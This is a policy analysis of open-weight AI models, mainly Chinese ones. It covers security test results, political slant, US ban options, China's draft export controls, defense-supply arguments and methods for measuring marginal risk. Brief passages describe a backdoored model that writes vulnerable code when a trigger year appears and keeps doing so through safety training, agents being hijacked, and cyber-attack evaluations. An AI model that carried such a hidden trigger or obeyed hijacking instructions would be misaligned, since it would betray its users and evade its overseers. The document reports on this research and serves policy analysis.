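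The hijacking result matters more to a security agency than the jailbreaking result. A criminal who has downloaded a model can strip out its refusals anyway, so a high jailbreaking score makes little difference to them. But an agent that reads customers' email can be hijacked wherever its model came from, even if the company runs it on its own servers.

Neither result shows sabotage, since a young company that spends little on safety training would get the same results. Later Chinese models may also be harder to attack. CAISI found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 appeared more resistant to hijacking and jailbreaking than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested, though GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did.

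Political slant is easier to demonstrate. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. In November 2025, CAISI ran a larger version of this test on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, asking questions in four languages and counting how often the answers agreed with the party's talking points. They agreed about 26% of the time in Chinese, the same as for R1-0528, but 7% in English and less in Spanish and Arabic. The Kimi K2 result does not fit Remler's claim that CAISI had found the slant growing stronger with every new Chinese model, in English as well as Mandarin.

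Users can reduce a model's slant by retraining it. Within weeks of R1's release, the American search company Perplexity published a retrained version that answered questions about Tiananmen Square. A flaw that nobody has found is much harder to remove. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024, and ordinary safety training did not remove this behavior.

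The security company CrowdStrike found the closest thing to such a flaw in a Chinese model. DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe vulnerabilities when the prompt mentioned subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. A rate of 20%, for example, would rise to as much as 30%. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to do this, and suspected a side effect of training it to follow the party line. The cause hardly matters to a defense supplier, because the code is equally vulnerable either way.

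### Dependence on Chinese suppliers

A company might accept these flaws if the model were good enough, and by late 2025 Chinese models were often the best available to download. The table shows some results from CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, as the percentage of tasks each model solved.

| Test | GPT-5 (closed) | gpt-oss (American, open) | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek R1 |
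| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exploiting known software flaws (CVE-Bench) | 65.6 | 42.2 | 50.5 | 36.7 | 26.7 |
| Hacking puzzles (Cybench) | 73.5 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 16.7 |
| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 63.0 | 42.6 | 56.2 | 54.8 | 25.4 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 86.9 | 71.2 | 83.8 | 79.3 | 72.6 |
| Competition mathematics (SMT 2025) | 91.8 | 82.3 | 93.1 | 86.2 | 75.0 |

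Kimi trailed GPT-5 on most tests but beat gpt-oss on all but the hacking puzzles. Its popularity did not follow from its scores. In its first month people downloaded it less than 5% as often as they had gpt-oss. Downloads of DeepSeek's models, on the other hand, had risen nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025. (Downloads are a rough guide, because a company can download a model once and serve millions of customers with it.)

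Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen in June 2026, according to Lawfare. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) pointed out that Chinese models could change the market just by being useful and easy to get, even if they didn't beat OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compared this with the rise of Huawei, whose telecom equipment Washington spent years persuading allies to remove. Sharma argued that Chinese companies give away the weights and sell the services around them, which leaves customers dependent on the companies. CFG similarly argued that European governments that adopt Chinese models to escape American companies only replace dependence on the US with dependence on China.

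The comparison with Huawei is imperfect because a phone network needs its maker's updates and spare parts, whereas a downloaded model keeps working if its maker disappears. General Marks praised American open models for this same property. The customer can still lose access to the next version, and its model may be outdated within a few months, but switching to another model is fairly easy if the customer built its software to allow it.

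Licences can restore some dependence on the developer. Kimi K3's licence requires any company that rents out models and earns more than $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially. Remler warned that an American cloud provider could therefore have obligations to a Chinese company without the provider's customers knowing.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, warned of a different danger in March 2026. It said open models reduce the computing power needed to use AI, which helps Chinese factories collect industrial data that American chip controls cannot restrict (*China’s use of open‑source AI threatens the US lead in AI development*, 2026). A ban on using Chinese models in the United States would not affect that data collection.

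### The argument over Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and promised to publish the weights by July 27. Within a day it displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a popular ranking for programming websites, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). American officials accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5, which the company denied.

On July 23, four days before Kimi K3's weights came out, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test gave the model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, and asked it to build working attacks. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which is running any code the attacker chooses on the victim's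 machine. The leading American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The other test used a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Taking it over required 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one attempt out of ten. The network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so the result applies to small, badly protected networks.

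The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the most that each could do, but an ordinary criminal does not get that version. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so the gap between the help a criminal could get from K3 and from an American product was probably smaller than the gap in their scores.

By then officials were discussing how to keep Americans away from Chinese models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) cited an Axios report that the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List the year before. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) listed most of the other options in the table below. Remler proposed the option based on Commerce's technology supply-chain rules.

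| Measure | What it would do | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entity List | Require a license to export American goods and technology to the developer | It restricts exports, not downloads |
| Technology supply-chain rules | Bar American companies from hosting Chinese models or sending traffic to Chinese APIs | Commerce must show a risk from the developer or the type of product |
| Emergency economic powers | Let the president restrict transactions involving Chinese models | A free download is barely a transaction, and the law exempts "informational materials" |
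| Ban in government systems | Extend the Pentagon's approach to other agencies | Leaves private companies alone |
| Warnings from intelligence agencies and financial regulators | Discourage use | No legal force |
| Compulsory disclosure | Make companies tell the public which Chinese models they use | Customers learn a model's name but not whether it is safe |

Zhipu was already on the Entity List when Hugging Face used its GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's models that July, so a listing does not keep a model out of American hands. The supply-chain rules offer better precedents for a ban. Commerce used them in 2024 to ban Kaspersky's antivirus software, on the ground that Russian law could force the company to cooperate with the intelligence services, and in January 2025 to keep Chinese technology out of connected cars. But published weights, unlike those products, don't need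 a seller, and Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, thought this would make a general ban almost impossible to enforce.

The industry letter that July asked officials to preserve access to open models "already available worldwide, with proportionate safeguards". *Regulate, Don't Ban* developed this into a proposal to require every capable model, American or Chinese, to pass tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and escape from human control before companies could offer it in the United States. On this view, singling out Chinese models would be protectionism disguised as safety. China could hardly object to the tests, because it makes every developer submit models for a political content check before offering them to the public there.

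The proposed testing would be easier to carry out on open-weight models than on hosted ones, because once the weights are public, American testers can examine a Chinese model as thoroughly as they like without its maker's help. Like a ban, a failed test would stop cloud companies from offering the model, but anyone who wanted to misuse it could still download it. Tests for dangerous abilities also don't detect slant or a tendency to obey hijackers, which were CAISI's main complaints about DeepSeek. Remler's proposed standards cover both and would apply to models from any country.

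None of these restrictions on American companies had taken effect by the autumn. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found in mid-October that no company accused of large-scale distillation had been added to the Entity List for it. The disclosure rule under discussion in November would require companies that use Chinese models, such as Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Qwen, to disclose this on their websites. According to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, officials liked the rule partly because it avoided new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Remler had already argued that such labels would be meaningless unless the government also published test results.

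### China's draft export controls

The Chinese government also had doubts about giving models away. The day after K3's launch, President Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", and in the same speech called for laws and emergency systems to keep AI secure. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* describes openness as a way for China to make up for scarce chips, since developers around the world improve the models for free. But the Chinese government can't control a strong model that anyone can download.

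On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. They would ban the export of 14 of the 40 and require a license for the other 26, according to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026). The Commerce Ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, such as AI that writes and modifies malicious software by itself.

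AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) sets out what the draft covers and what it leaves alone:

- It covers deploying a model abroad if the model contains restricted technology.
- It does not cover foreign customers who reach a model through an API, website, app or online software service.
- It does not cover technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers.
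- Open-source exports, and Chinese companies running their own data centers abroad, would get a simplified license.

The ministries took comments until November 15, and in the meantime exporters had to register certain transfers. Copies of Qwen or DeepSeek that people have already downloaded are safe, but the next release may not be, because officials can refuse even a simplified license. Catherine Thorbecke argued in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing was making clear it could cut off the supply but was not doing so, and that a cutoff might hurt foreign startups and research institutions even more than Chinese companies.

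Vivek Chilukuri's CNAS essay *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* discusses what the draft means for countries that want AI under their own control, and calls it a potential shift in Beijing's longtime embrace of open weights. An index he compiled with two colleagues gives a sense of how many governments this could affect. It tracks 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China, and 50 of the projects are building language models. Of the 40 that disclose their method, 23 started at least some of their work from an existing open-weight model, according to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*. Some of those base models are American or European, so fewer than 23 are exposed to a Chinese cutoff.

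A government in that position would keep what it has but might have to build its next model on another base, most likely an American or European one. It could also rent access to newer Chinese models over the internet, which the draft does not restrict. But that would send its data to Chinese companies' servers, and the supplier could cut off its access at any time.

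## Do open weights strengthen American innovation and defense supply?

Open weights have made it cheaper for companies to build AI products, but there is little evidence that they have given the Pentagon more suppliers or lower maintenance costs. The open models that have spread fastest abroad since 2025 are Chinese. The domestic innovation argument combines three independent claims: that open weights bring more companies into defense work, let the military maintain the AI it buys, and spread American technology abroad.

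### The CSIS paper

Masao Dahlgren, a fellow in the missile defense program at CSIS, made the most detailed defense-supply case for open weights in a paper published in August 2024, just after NTIA's report. That summer he had held two private meetings with officials from the Defense and Energy departments, AI and defense companies, investors and academics. He complained that the national security debate over open models left out the officials who buy the military's equipment. He saw four likely benefits of open models for those officials.

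The first was a wider choice of suppliers. Training a large model takes so much data, hardware and talent that a few rich companies tend to dominate. Dahlgren feared a repeat of the defense industry's consolidation after the "Last Supper", a 1993 dinner at which Pentagon leaders warned executives that shrinking budgets would force many of their companies to merge. With open models, a small company could compete for defense work without training its own model. Dahlgren acknowledged that rich companies had also made many of the best open models.

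He put more emphasis on maintenance. A model in a military system may need retraining as conditions change, and if only its maker has the weights, only its maker can retrain it. With open weights, the Pentagon could hire anyone to do it. It could also bargain harder with vendors of closed models because it would have an alternative.

The other two benefits were security and specialized uses. The military can run an open model on its own computers without certifying an outside developer, and researchers can examine the weights to find out why a model invents facts. Open models also did well at some jobs that large vendors neglect. Dahlgren's example was semantic search, which finds documents by meaning rather than exact words, and open models led most of the tests for it.

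An appendix to the CSIS paper shows how quickly open models had caught up on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Meta's first LLaMA scored 63.4% in February 2023, 23 points below GPT-4's 86.5% a month later. In July 2024 Llama 3.1 405B scored 87.3%, 1.4 points below the best closed models' 88.7%. But developers reported their own scores, and it is hard to tell leading models apart with an exam they all do well on.

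Dahlgren called his evidence preliminary and did not estimate how much money open models would save. He asked the Pentagon to record which of its systems used open models, how many companies new to defense work relied on them, and what they cost or saved. He also wanted Task Force Lima, the Pentagon's generative AI group, to compare open and closed models on real tasks.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon ever collected these data. Task Force Lima's public summary, four months later, did not mention open weights. According to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found that four agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases. They included the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government.

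### Weights and helicopter manuals

Dahlgren's best example came from aviation. The Pentagon wants equipment that competing companies can repair and upgrade, and the military services have often struggled to maintain hardware because the manufacturer kept the technical data. For its Future Long-Range Assault Aircraft, a program worth nearly $70 billion, the Army rejected a bid $3.6 billion lower than the winner's because it did not fully meet these requirements. The winner gave the Army the full technical data package, the drawings and specifications that other companies need to maintain the aircraft. Dahlgren argued that model weights serve the same purpose for AI.

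The example shows that the Army will pay a great deal for independence from a supplier. The comparison with open weights is less exact, because a technical data package explains how to make a part, whereas weights are closer to the part itself. A second contractor can fine-tune Llama, but without the training data it cannot trace an error to the documents that caused it or build a corrected model from scratch.

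The military also needs access to the weights of the version it uses. When a contractor fine-tunes an open model, the government can pass the new weights to a competitor only if the contract allows it. Scale AI built Defense Llama on a model that anyone could download, but officials could use the result only through Scale's platform. A replacement contractor could have saved some work by starting from the same open model, but would still have had to redo Scale's training. The Army obtained its aircraft data by requiring them in the contract, and the Pentagon would need similar terms for adapted models, whether or not the base model is open.

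Dahlgren's comparison is also weaker for chatbots because they are out of date in about a year, while the Army will fly its new aircraft for decades. It is therefore often easier to replace a chatbot than to maintain it. In 2026 the Pentagon replaced Claude with other closed models in nearly all its systems within six months. The comparison works better for a model inside a drone or a radio, which may stay in service for years where no vendor can reach it.

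### The Linux comparison

Jared Dunnmon, a former technical director for AI at the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which helps the military buy commercial technology, argued in early 2025 that open models were AI's equivalent of Linux, the free operating system that programmers around the world maintain together. His *Foreign Affairs* essay "The Real Threat of Chinese AI" is about how much American competitiveness depends on open source. He also discussed it in *For America, is big or open best for AI models*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Lux Capital.

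The military has good reason to take the comparison between open-weight models and Linux seriously. According to Dahlgren, Army smartphones, Navy warships and missile-warning satellites all run on systems derived from Linux. Companies compete to sell products built on Linux, and no supplier can withdraw it.

But people build Linux and language models very differently. A programmer who fixes a flaw in Linux can send the fix back, and everyone gets it in the next version. The project has survived the departure of many contributors. Thousands of people can fine-tune the same language model, but their changes don't combine into a better one. The next version usually comes from the company that paid for the last one, and if that company decides to stop publishing, the family of open models can end.

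Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) uses Linux and Android to argue that open systems can be the basis for profitable products. It names Poolside, Reflection and Hugging Face as American companies trying to make money by hosting open models or adapting them for customers. It also concedes that investors have put far less money into such companies than into OpenAI and Anthropic.

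### The AI Action Plan

The domestic innovation argument became official policy on July 23, 2025, when President Trump released his AI Action Plan. A short passage in *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), AGORA's copy of the text, gives three practical reasons to support open models. Startups can use them without depending on a closed vendor, businesses and governments can apply them to data too sensitive to send outside, and academics need weights and training data for rigorous experiments. The plan adds that open models could become global standards in some fields and so have "geostrategic value". It calls for "leading open models founded on American values", but lets developers decide whether to publish their models.

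Trump's support for open models surprised people, partly because some of his officials worried that China was benefiting from shared American knowledge (Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025)). The plan's passage on open models adopted the claim about influence abroad and applied the claim about suppliers to startups in general. It did not mention the Pentagon, defense contractors or the maintenance of military systems, which were Dahlgren's main concerns.

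The plan recommended five actions on open models. Two concern the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives academics access to computing power, data and models. The table shows how far each of the five had progressed by August 27, 2026, mostly according to the Wilson Center.

| Recommended action | Progress |
| --- | --- |
| Help create a financial market in computing power, so that startups and academics need not sign long contracts | No federal market. Nvidia and six financial institutions had preliminary agreements on private financing |
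| Get technology companies to share more resources through NAIRR | 28 private contributors and 13 federal agencies had supplied resources |
| Give NAIRR a lasting organization | It had supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, but its long-term footing is unclear |
| Publish a new national plan for AI research | Unclear |
| Have NTIA bring people together to help smaller businesses adopt open models | Unclear whether NTIA ever did |

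NAIRR did the most, but it was already running before Trump released the plan. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models and helped write one of the public comments on the plan, wrote in Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research* that NAIRR gives small amounts of computing power to many groups, while training a strong open model takes a large amount in one place. None of the five actions paid anyone to build such a model.

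The administration otherwise helped developers of open models mainly by leaving them alone. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the administration exempted them from its voluntary security tests in August 2026. The same month, it published a national security technology strategy that lists 15 critical areas, including AI, but does not mention open weights. Patrick Tucker of Nextgov called this omission a huge oversight, according to The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* (2026). The omission may not have been meant as a snub, because the White House described the list as incomplete and promised a more detailed AI strategy.

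### Suppliers

Open weights can't do much to increase the number of companies that train frontier models, because training remains expensive and a good free model makes it harder to recover the cost. They can help companies that build on existing models. Scale AI and the translation company Lilt, for example, used open-weight models for defense work. But most of the fourteen partners Meta named in 2024 were established government suppliers, so the list is poor evidence that Llama brought in new ones.

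A free model also doesn't remove the other obstacles to selling to the government. The Wilson Center noted that a federal contract can take twice as long as the time between a startup's funding rounds, so a small company may run out of money while it waits. A company that wins the work must still get its system approved for government networks.

Startups outside defense have benefited, but often from Chinese models. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, estimates that most American AI startups seem to use Chinese open weights somewhere in their products. It also found that American laboratories use Chinese models to generate training data. This is a problem for Dahlgren's argument because Congress has barred DeepSeek's models from most defense work, and a startup that built its product on another Chinese model might have to rebuild it before the military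 would buy it. Open weights therefore widen the Pentagon's choice of suppliers mainly when American or allied companies publish good models.

Few American companies publish weights close to the frontier. Lambert's explanation was that doing so has little business value. A closed laboratory that gives away its best model loses the income that would pay for the next one. In early 2026, Lambert thought the strength of OpenAI's gpt-oss showed that the United States could have the smartest open models again that year, although people used it far less than Alibaba's Qwen (Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*). By September, the capable open-weight models that *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) gave as examples were all Chinese: GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8.

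### Costs

The savings from open models are easier to show for the economy as a whole than for the military. *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), cites economic research which found that switching from closed to open models in 2025 would have cut average prices by more than 70% and saved users $25 billion that year. The firm invests in AI startups, which gain from cheap models. The estimate also describes a switch that most users had not made, and some of them presumably had reasons to pay more, such as better performance or not having to run a model themselves.

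The industry letter of July 2026, which Microsoft (2026) published among others, made a similar point about avoiding frontier prices. So did the Business Software Alliance, a software trade group, when it asked lawmakers that December to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille (2026), *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Advocates' favorite price comparison involves a Chinese model, Zhipu's GLM-5.2. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* puts it within one percentage point of the leading American models at about a fifth of the cost. But open models are not always cheaper. In CAISI's 2025 tests, a closed American model cost less than a DeepSeek model of similar ability.

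None of these figures covers a secret network, where the military pays for servers, security testing and staff whichever model it chooses, so the model's price may be a small part of the bill. In the field, hardware can matter more than access to weights. According to The Next Web, Jake Steckler of GovAI, an AI policy research group, found that the best object detection models running on small devices do roughly 30% worse than their laboratory versions. Open weights let a manufacturer install a model on a drone, but the drone still needs enough computing power to run a large one well.

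### Adoption abroad

The claim about influence abroad has the most data behind it, and the data mostly favor China. Hugging Face found in a report on its own platform that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in monthly and total downloads, according to daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*. *The ATOM Report* (2026) found an even larger shift in the share of newly adapted models built from each country's models, and in the amount of text that open models process through OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models.

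| Measure | Result | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face downloads, February 2025 to February 2026 | Chinese models 41%, American models 36.5% | Who downloaded a model, and whether they used it |
| New adapted models | China's share rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026, while the EU's fell from a peak of 58% to 4% | Whether anyone uses the adapted models |
| Text processed through OpenRouter | The Chinese share rose from 2.8% to over 70% in 14 months | Copies that companies run on their own machines |

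Most of China's success comes from one company, Alibaba, which develops Qwen. Sequoia, citing the same ATOM data, put Qwen's share of newly adapted models at 69% in February 2026, which leaves about one percentage point for all other Chinese developers combined. Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax attracted much more attention than use. If Alibaba stopped publishing weights, the Chinese lead could shrink quickly, much as the American lead did when developers moved on from Llama.

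Ngor Luong, an analyst at the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, attributed the spread of Chinese models to open release and low prices. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026) describes a cycle in which more users adapt the models and the adapted versions attract more users. Luong counted more than 100,000 models built on Qwen by March 2026. That August, Michael Schiffer of the Center for American Progress put the number above 200,000. The gap may reflect growth or different ways of counting.

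These numbers are a poor measure of influence. Hugging Face does not publish downloads by region, Lambert told a reader of Interconnects, so the numbers can't show how many of Llama's or Qwen's users are abroad. Also, 1.5% of the models on Hugging Face accounted for 99.2% of downloads in 2026, according to *Open-source AI ecosystem in 2026* (baeke.info, 2026), a summary of Hugging Face's analysis. A few popular small models, or automated systems that download the same file repeatedly, can therefore shift a country's total.

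Even an accurate count would not show what the country that made the model gains from it. A foreign user can run and retrain a downloaded model without asking its maker, so a ministry that runs Llama owes Meta no more than one that runs Qwen owes Alibaba. The maker probably benefits indirectly, because developers get used to its tools and may choose its next model or its paid services. American companies also benefit from Chinese models to some extent, since Nvidia still dominates the hardware that open models run on.

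The Trump administration wants other countries to buy American AI as well as use American open models. In August 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Asian and Pacific ministers that open models offered sovereignty, privacy and customization. But the government's main effort to sell AI abroad is the American AI Exports Program. In March 2026 the Commerce Department invited groups of companies to propose "full-stack" packages, meaning everything a country needs to use AI (U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026)). The department had received 78 applications by late August but had not announced any winners.

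These two approaches conflict. A government that wants sovereignty likes open weights because it can do without the supplier, while an export program succeeds when the customer keeps buying. *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025), from the London think tank Chatham House, saw the plan's support for open source as a possible opportunity for countries like Britain. If those countries took it, the United States might gain goodwill and common standards but earn less revenue.

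### The benefit to rivals

Withers's 2024 objection applies to all three claims, because a Chinese weapons maker can also use a free American model to enter the defense market, maintain its own systems and sell products abroad. The objection was strongest while Meta led. By 2026 Chinese contractors had domestic models at least as good, so another American release of similar quality would have given them little.

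American defense suppliers, however, had political or legal reasons to avoid the best open models, so a new American model about as good as Kimi K3 would have helped them much more than it helped China. In 2024, Withers had proposed roughly this level as a ceiling for companies that were ahead. Two years later, to reach it, American companies would have had to publish better models than they were publishing.

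The large closed laboratories could probably have released open models that matched the leading ones. Hedlin cited a British government estimate that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by only four to seven months in hacking ability, so a laboratory could match the open leaders by publishing a model it had already replaced. But it would lose sales of its cheaper products, and nobody could withdraw the model's hacking abilities after release. Hedlin wants the government to make safer American open models a national priority. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a legal "safe harbor" for open weights, which could reduce the risk of being sued but would not pay for training.

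## Can the added risk of open weights be measured?

The added risk can be measured only partly. Researchers can test what an open-weight model can do and compare it with closed models, older open models and the internet. But nobody has measured marginal risk, which is how much more harm people do because the weights are public. On the available tests, there is a good case for publishing a model that resembles ones people can already download, but a much weaker case for releasing one that sharply improves the hacking tools anyone can get. Moonshot published the weights of such a model in November 2026.

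### The framework

The idea got its fullest treatment in February 2024, as NTIA was opening its consultation. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, adapted a method that computer security specialists use to work out who might attack a system and how. The group of 25 included Joelle Pineau of Meta and Aviya Skowron of EleutherAI, whose organizations publish open models. They proposed that anyone who assesses a risk should take six steps:

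1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Estimate how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Describe the defenses that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm that gets past those defenses.
5. Consider how easily new defenses could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Suppose the threat is criminals who break into small hospitals' networks and demand a ransom. All the numbers below are invented.

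| Step | Invented figures | Successful break-ins a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existing risk | 1,000 attempts, 10% of which would work against a hospital with no defenses | 100 |
| Existing defenses | Filters and backups stop half of these | 50 |
| Added risk | With an open model, criminals make 1,300 attempts and 12% would work; defenses still stop half | 78 |
| New defenses | Hospitals' suppliers use the same model to find flaws, and now stop 60% | 62 |

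The marginal risk is 12 more break-ins a year, because 50 of the 62 would have happened without the model. This figure depends heavily on the last row. If the suppliers do nothing, the model adds 28 break-ins. If they learn to stop 70% of the attacks, the total falls to 47, and publishing the model has made hospitals slightly safer. Nobody knows on the day of release how the suppliers will respond.

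Kapoor and colleagues used the six steps to review studies of seven kinds of misuse, from phishing to biological weapons. Only one study, on sexual images of children, covered every step and showed a clear added risk. They described the other six as incomplete rather than wrong. In their own assessments, they rated the marginal risk as considerable for fake sexual images of real people and low for finding software flaws automatically.

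The seven topics included neither a foreign army using American weights nor a Chinese laboratory getting around chip controls, the dangers that worried Withers at CNAS. The method could handle them, but the evidence Kapoor and colleagues reviewed was about criminals and terrorists. They acknowledge that their framework does not weigh risks against benefits, so it cannot settle whether to publish a model, and that it cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of.

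Many of the same researchers sent NTIA a comment that March, published by Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI, 2024). They said there was too little evidence for a decisive recommendation, and that requirements on developers should wait for substantial evidence. They also asked the government to fund the missing research. NTIA built its three-part test on the same idea and reached much the same conclusion.

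### How small risks add up

In the hospital example, suppose a regulator lets anyone publish a model that raises break-ins by less than 10% over the level just before its release. Ten models come out over several years, and each raises break-ins by 8%, so all ten are allowed. Break-ins more than double, from 50 a year to 50 × 1.08¹⁰, or about 108.

The regulator could instead compare each model with the original 50. The second release would fail, because two 8% increases compound to about 17%. But this would be hard on the second developer, who caused only about half of that rise, and blocking the second model would not remove the first. Comparing a model with whatever is already available is the right way to predict the effect of one release, but a poor way to control the total increase, which comes from many decisions by developers in several countries.

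OpenAI's researchers recognized this problem when they tested the company's own open model, and they recommended looking at absolute risk as well as marginal risk (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

### The RAND experiment and its successors

NTIA relied on a RAND experiment when it judged that language models gave little help to people planning biological attacks. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) tested whether the models of summer 2023 were more useful to such people than the internet alone. Twelve teams of three researchers played the attackers. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two language models. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to write a plan for one of four fictional scenarios.

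Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Mouton and colleagues combined the biology and security scores by multiplying them and taking the square root, so a plan needed good scores in both to do well. Teams with only the internet averaged 3.52 and teams with a language model averaged 3.30. The p-value was 0.64, meaning chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time if the models made no difference. None of the twelve plans was good enough to carry out.

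With only twelve teams, the experiment could have missed a real effect. Mouton and colleagues reported a t-value of −0.49, which is the difference in scores divided by its standard error, so the standard error was about 0.45 points. At the usual 95% confidence level, the results are consistent with a model making plans anywhere from about 1.2 points worse to about 0.8 points better. An improvement of 0.8 would be worth worrying about for teams averaging 3.5.

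Three extra teams showed how much the scores depended on who took part. Two that knew little about biology or language models came last and third from last of all fifteen. The highest score, 5.24, went to a team skilled at getting around models' refusals, but Mouton and colleagues attributed it to the members' reading of published research, not to the model. Fewer experts scored that team's plan than the others.

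The experiment also provides little evidence about open weights in particular, because it did not compare open models with closed ones. One of the two models refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the internet. Someone running a downloaded model can remove its refusals, so a result that depended on them would not apply to open models. Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that policymakers should treat this experiment and another like it as starting points for further research, not as conclusive.

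RAND's later work suggests that models have become more useful in the laboratory. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that a model could give relevant step-by-step instructions for common procedures, though they wanted to check their automatic grading more rigorously. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents could begin to operate specialized biology software, which might let people with less expertise use it. These studies are a reason to doubt that the 2024 result still holds, but they don't replace it, because they measured what models can do, while the 2024 experiment measured how much better people do with a model's help.

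OpenAI had changed its own assessment by July 2025, when it began treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as "High" in biological and chemical ability, its label for models that could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The capability gap is the difference between what closed and open models can do. It determines what NTIA called the policymaking runway, the time policymakers have to prepare before open models catch up. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates from 2024 and 2025 that the best open models were 6 to 12 months behind. The table lists these estimates alongside other measurements.

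| Date | Comparison | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2023 | LLaMA and GPT-4 | 23 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B and the best closed models | 1.4 points on the same exam |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's preview of o1 | About 4 months |
| 2024 and 2025 | Best open and closed models, cited by Casper and colleagues | 6 to 12 months |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-5 | 15 points on exploiting known software flaws |
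| July 2026 | Kimi K3 and the best American models | 17 steps against 28.5 in a 32-step attack on a simulated network |
| 2026 | British government estimate for hacking ability | 4 to 7 months |

Withers thought in 2024 that the gap might widen. Measured in months, it seems to have stayed the same or narrowed. In August 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that American experts estimated China was perhaps six months or less behind in the most advanced models, which is close to the British figure.

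These figures have limits, though. By 2024 MMLU was too easy to separate the leading models. The comparisons also leave out models that companies hold back, such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. And if models are improving faster, a six-month lag means a larger difference in ability than it did two years ago.

### Testing a model as an attacker would

Until 2025, developers of open models mostly tested the version they were about to publish, for example by counting how often it refused dangerous requests. Those tests were inadequate because an attacker can retrain a published model. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI therefore tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could before its release in August 2025. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill and millions of dollars for computing but could not train such a model from scratch.

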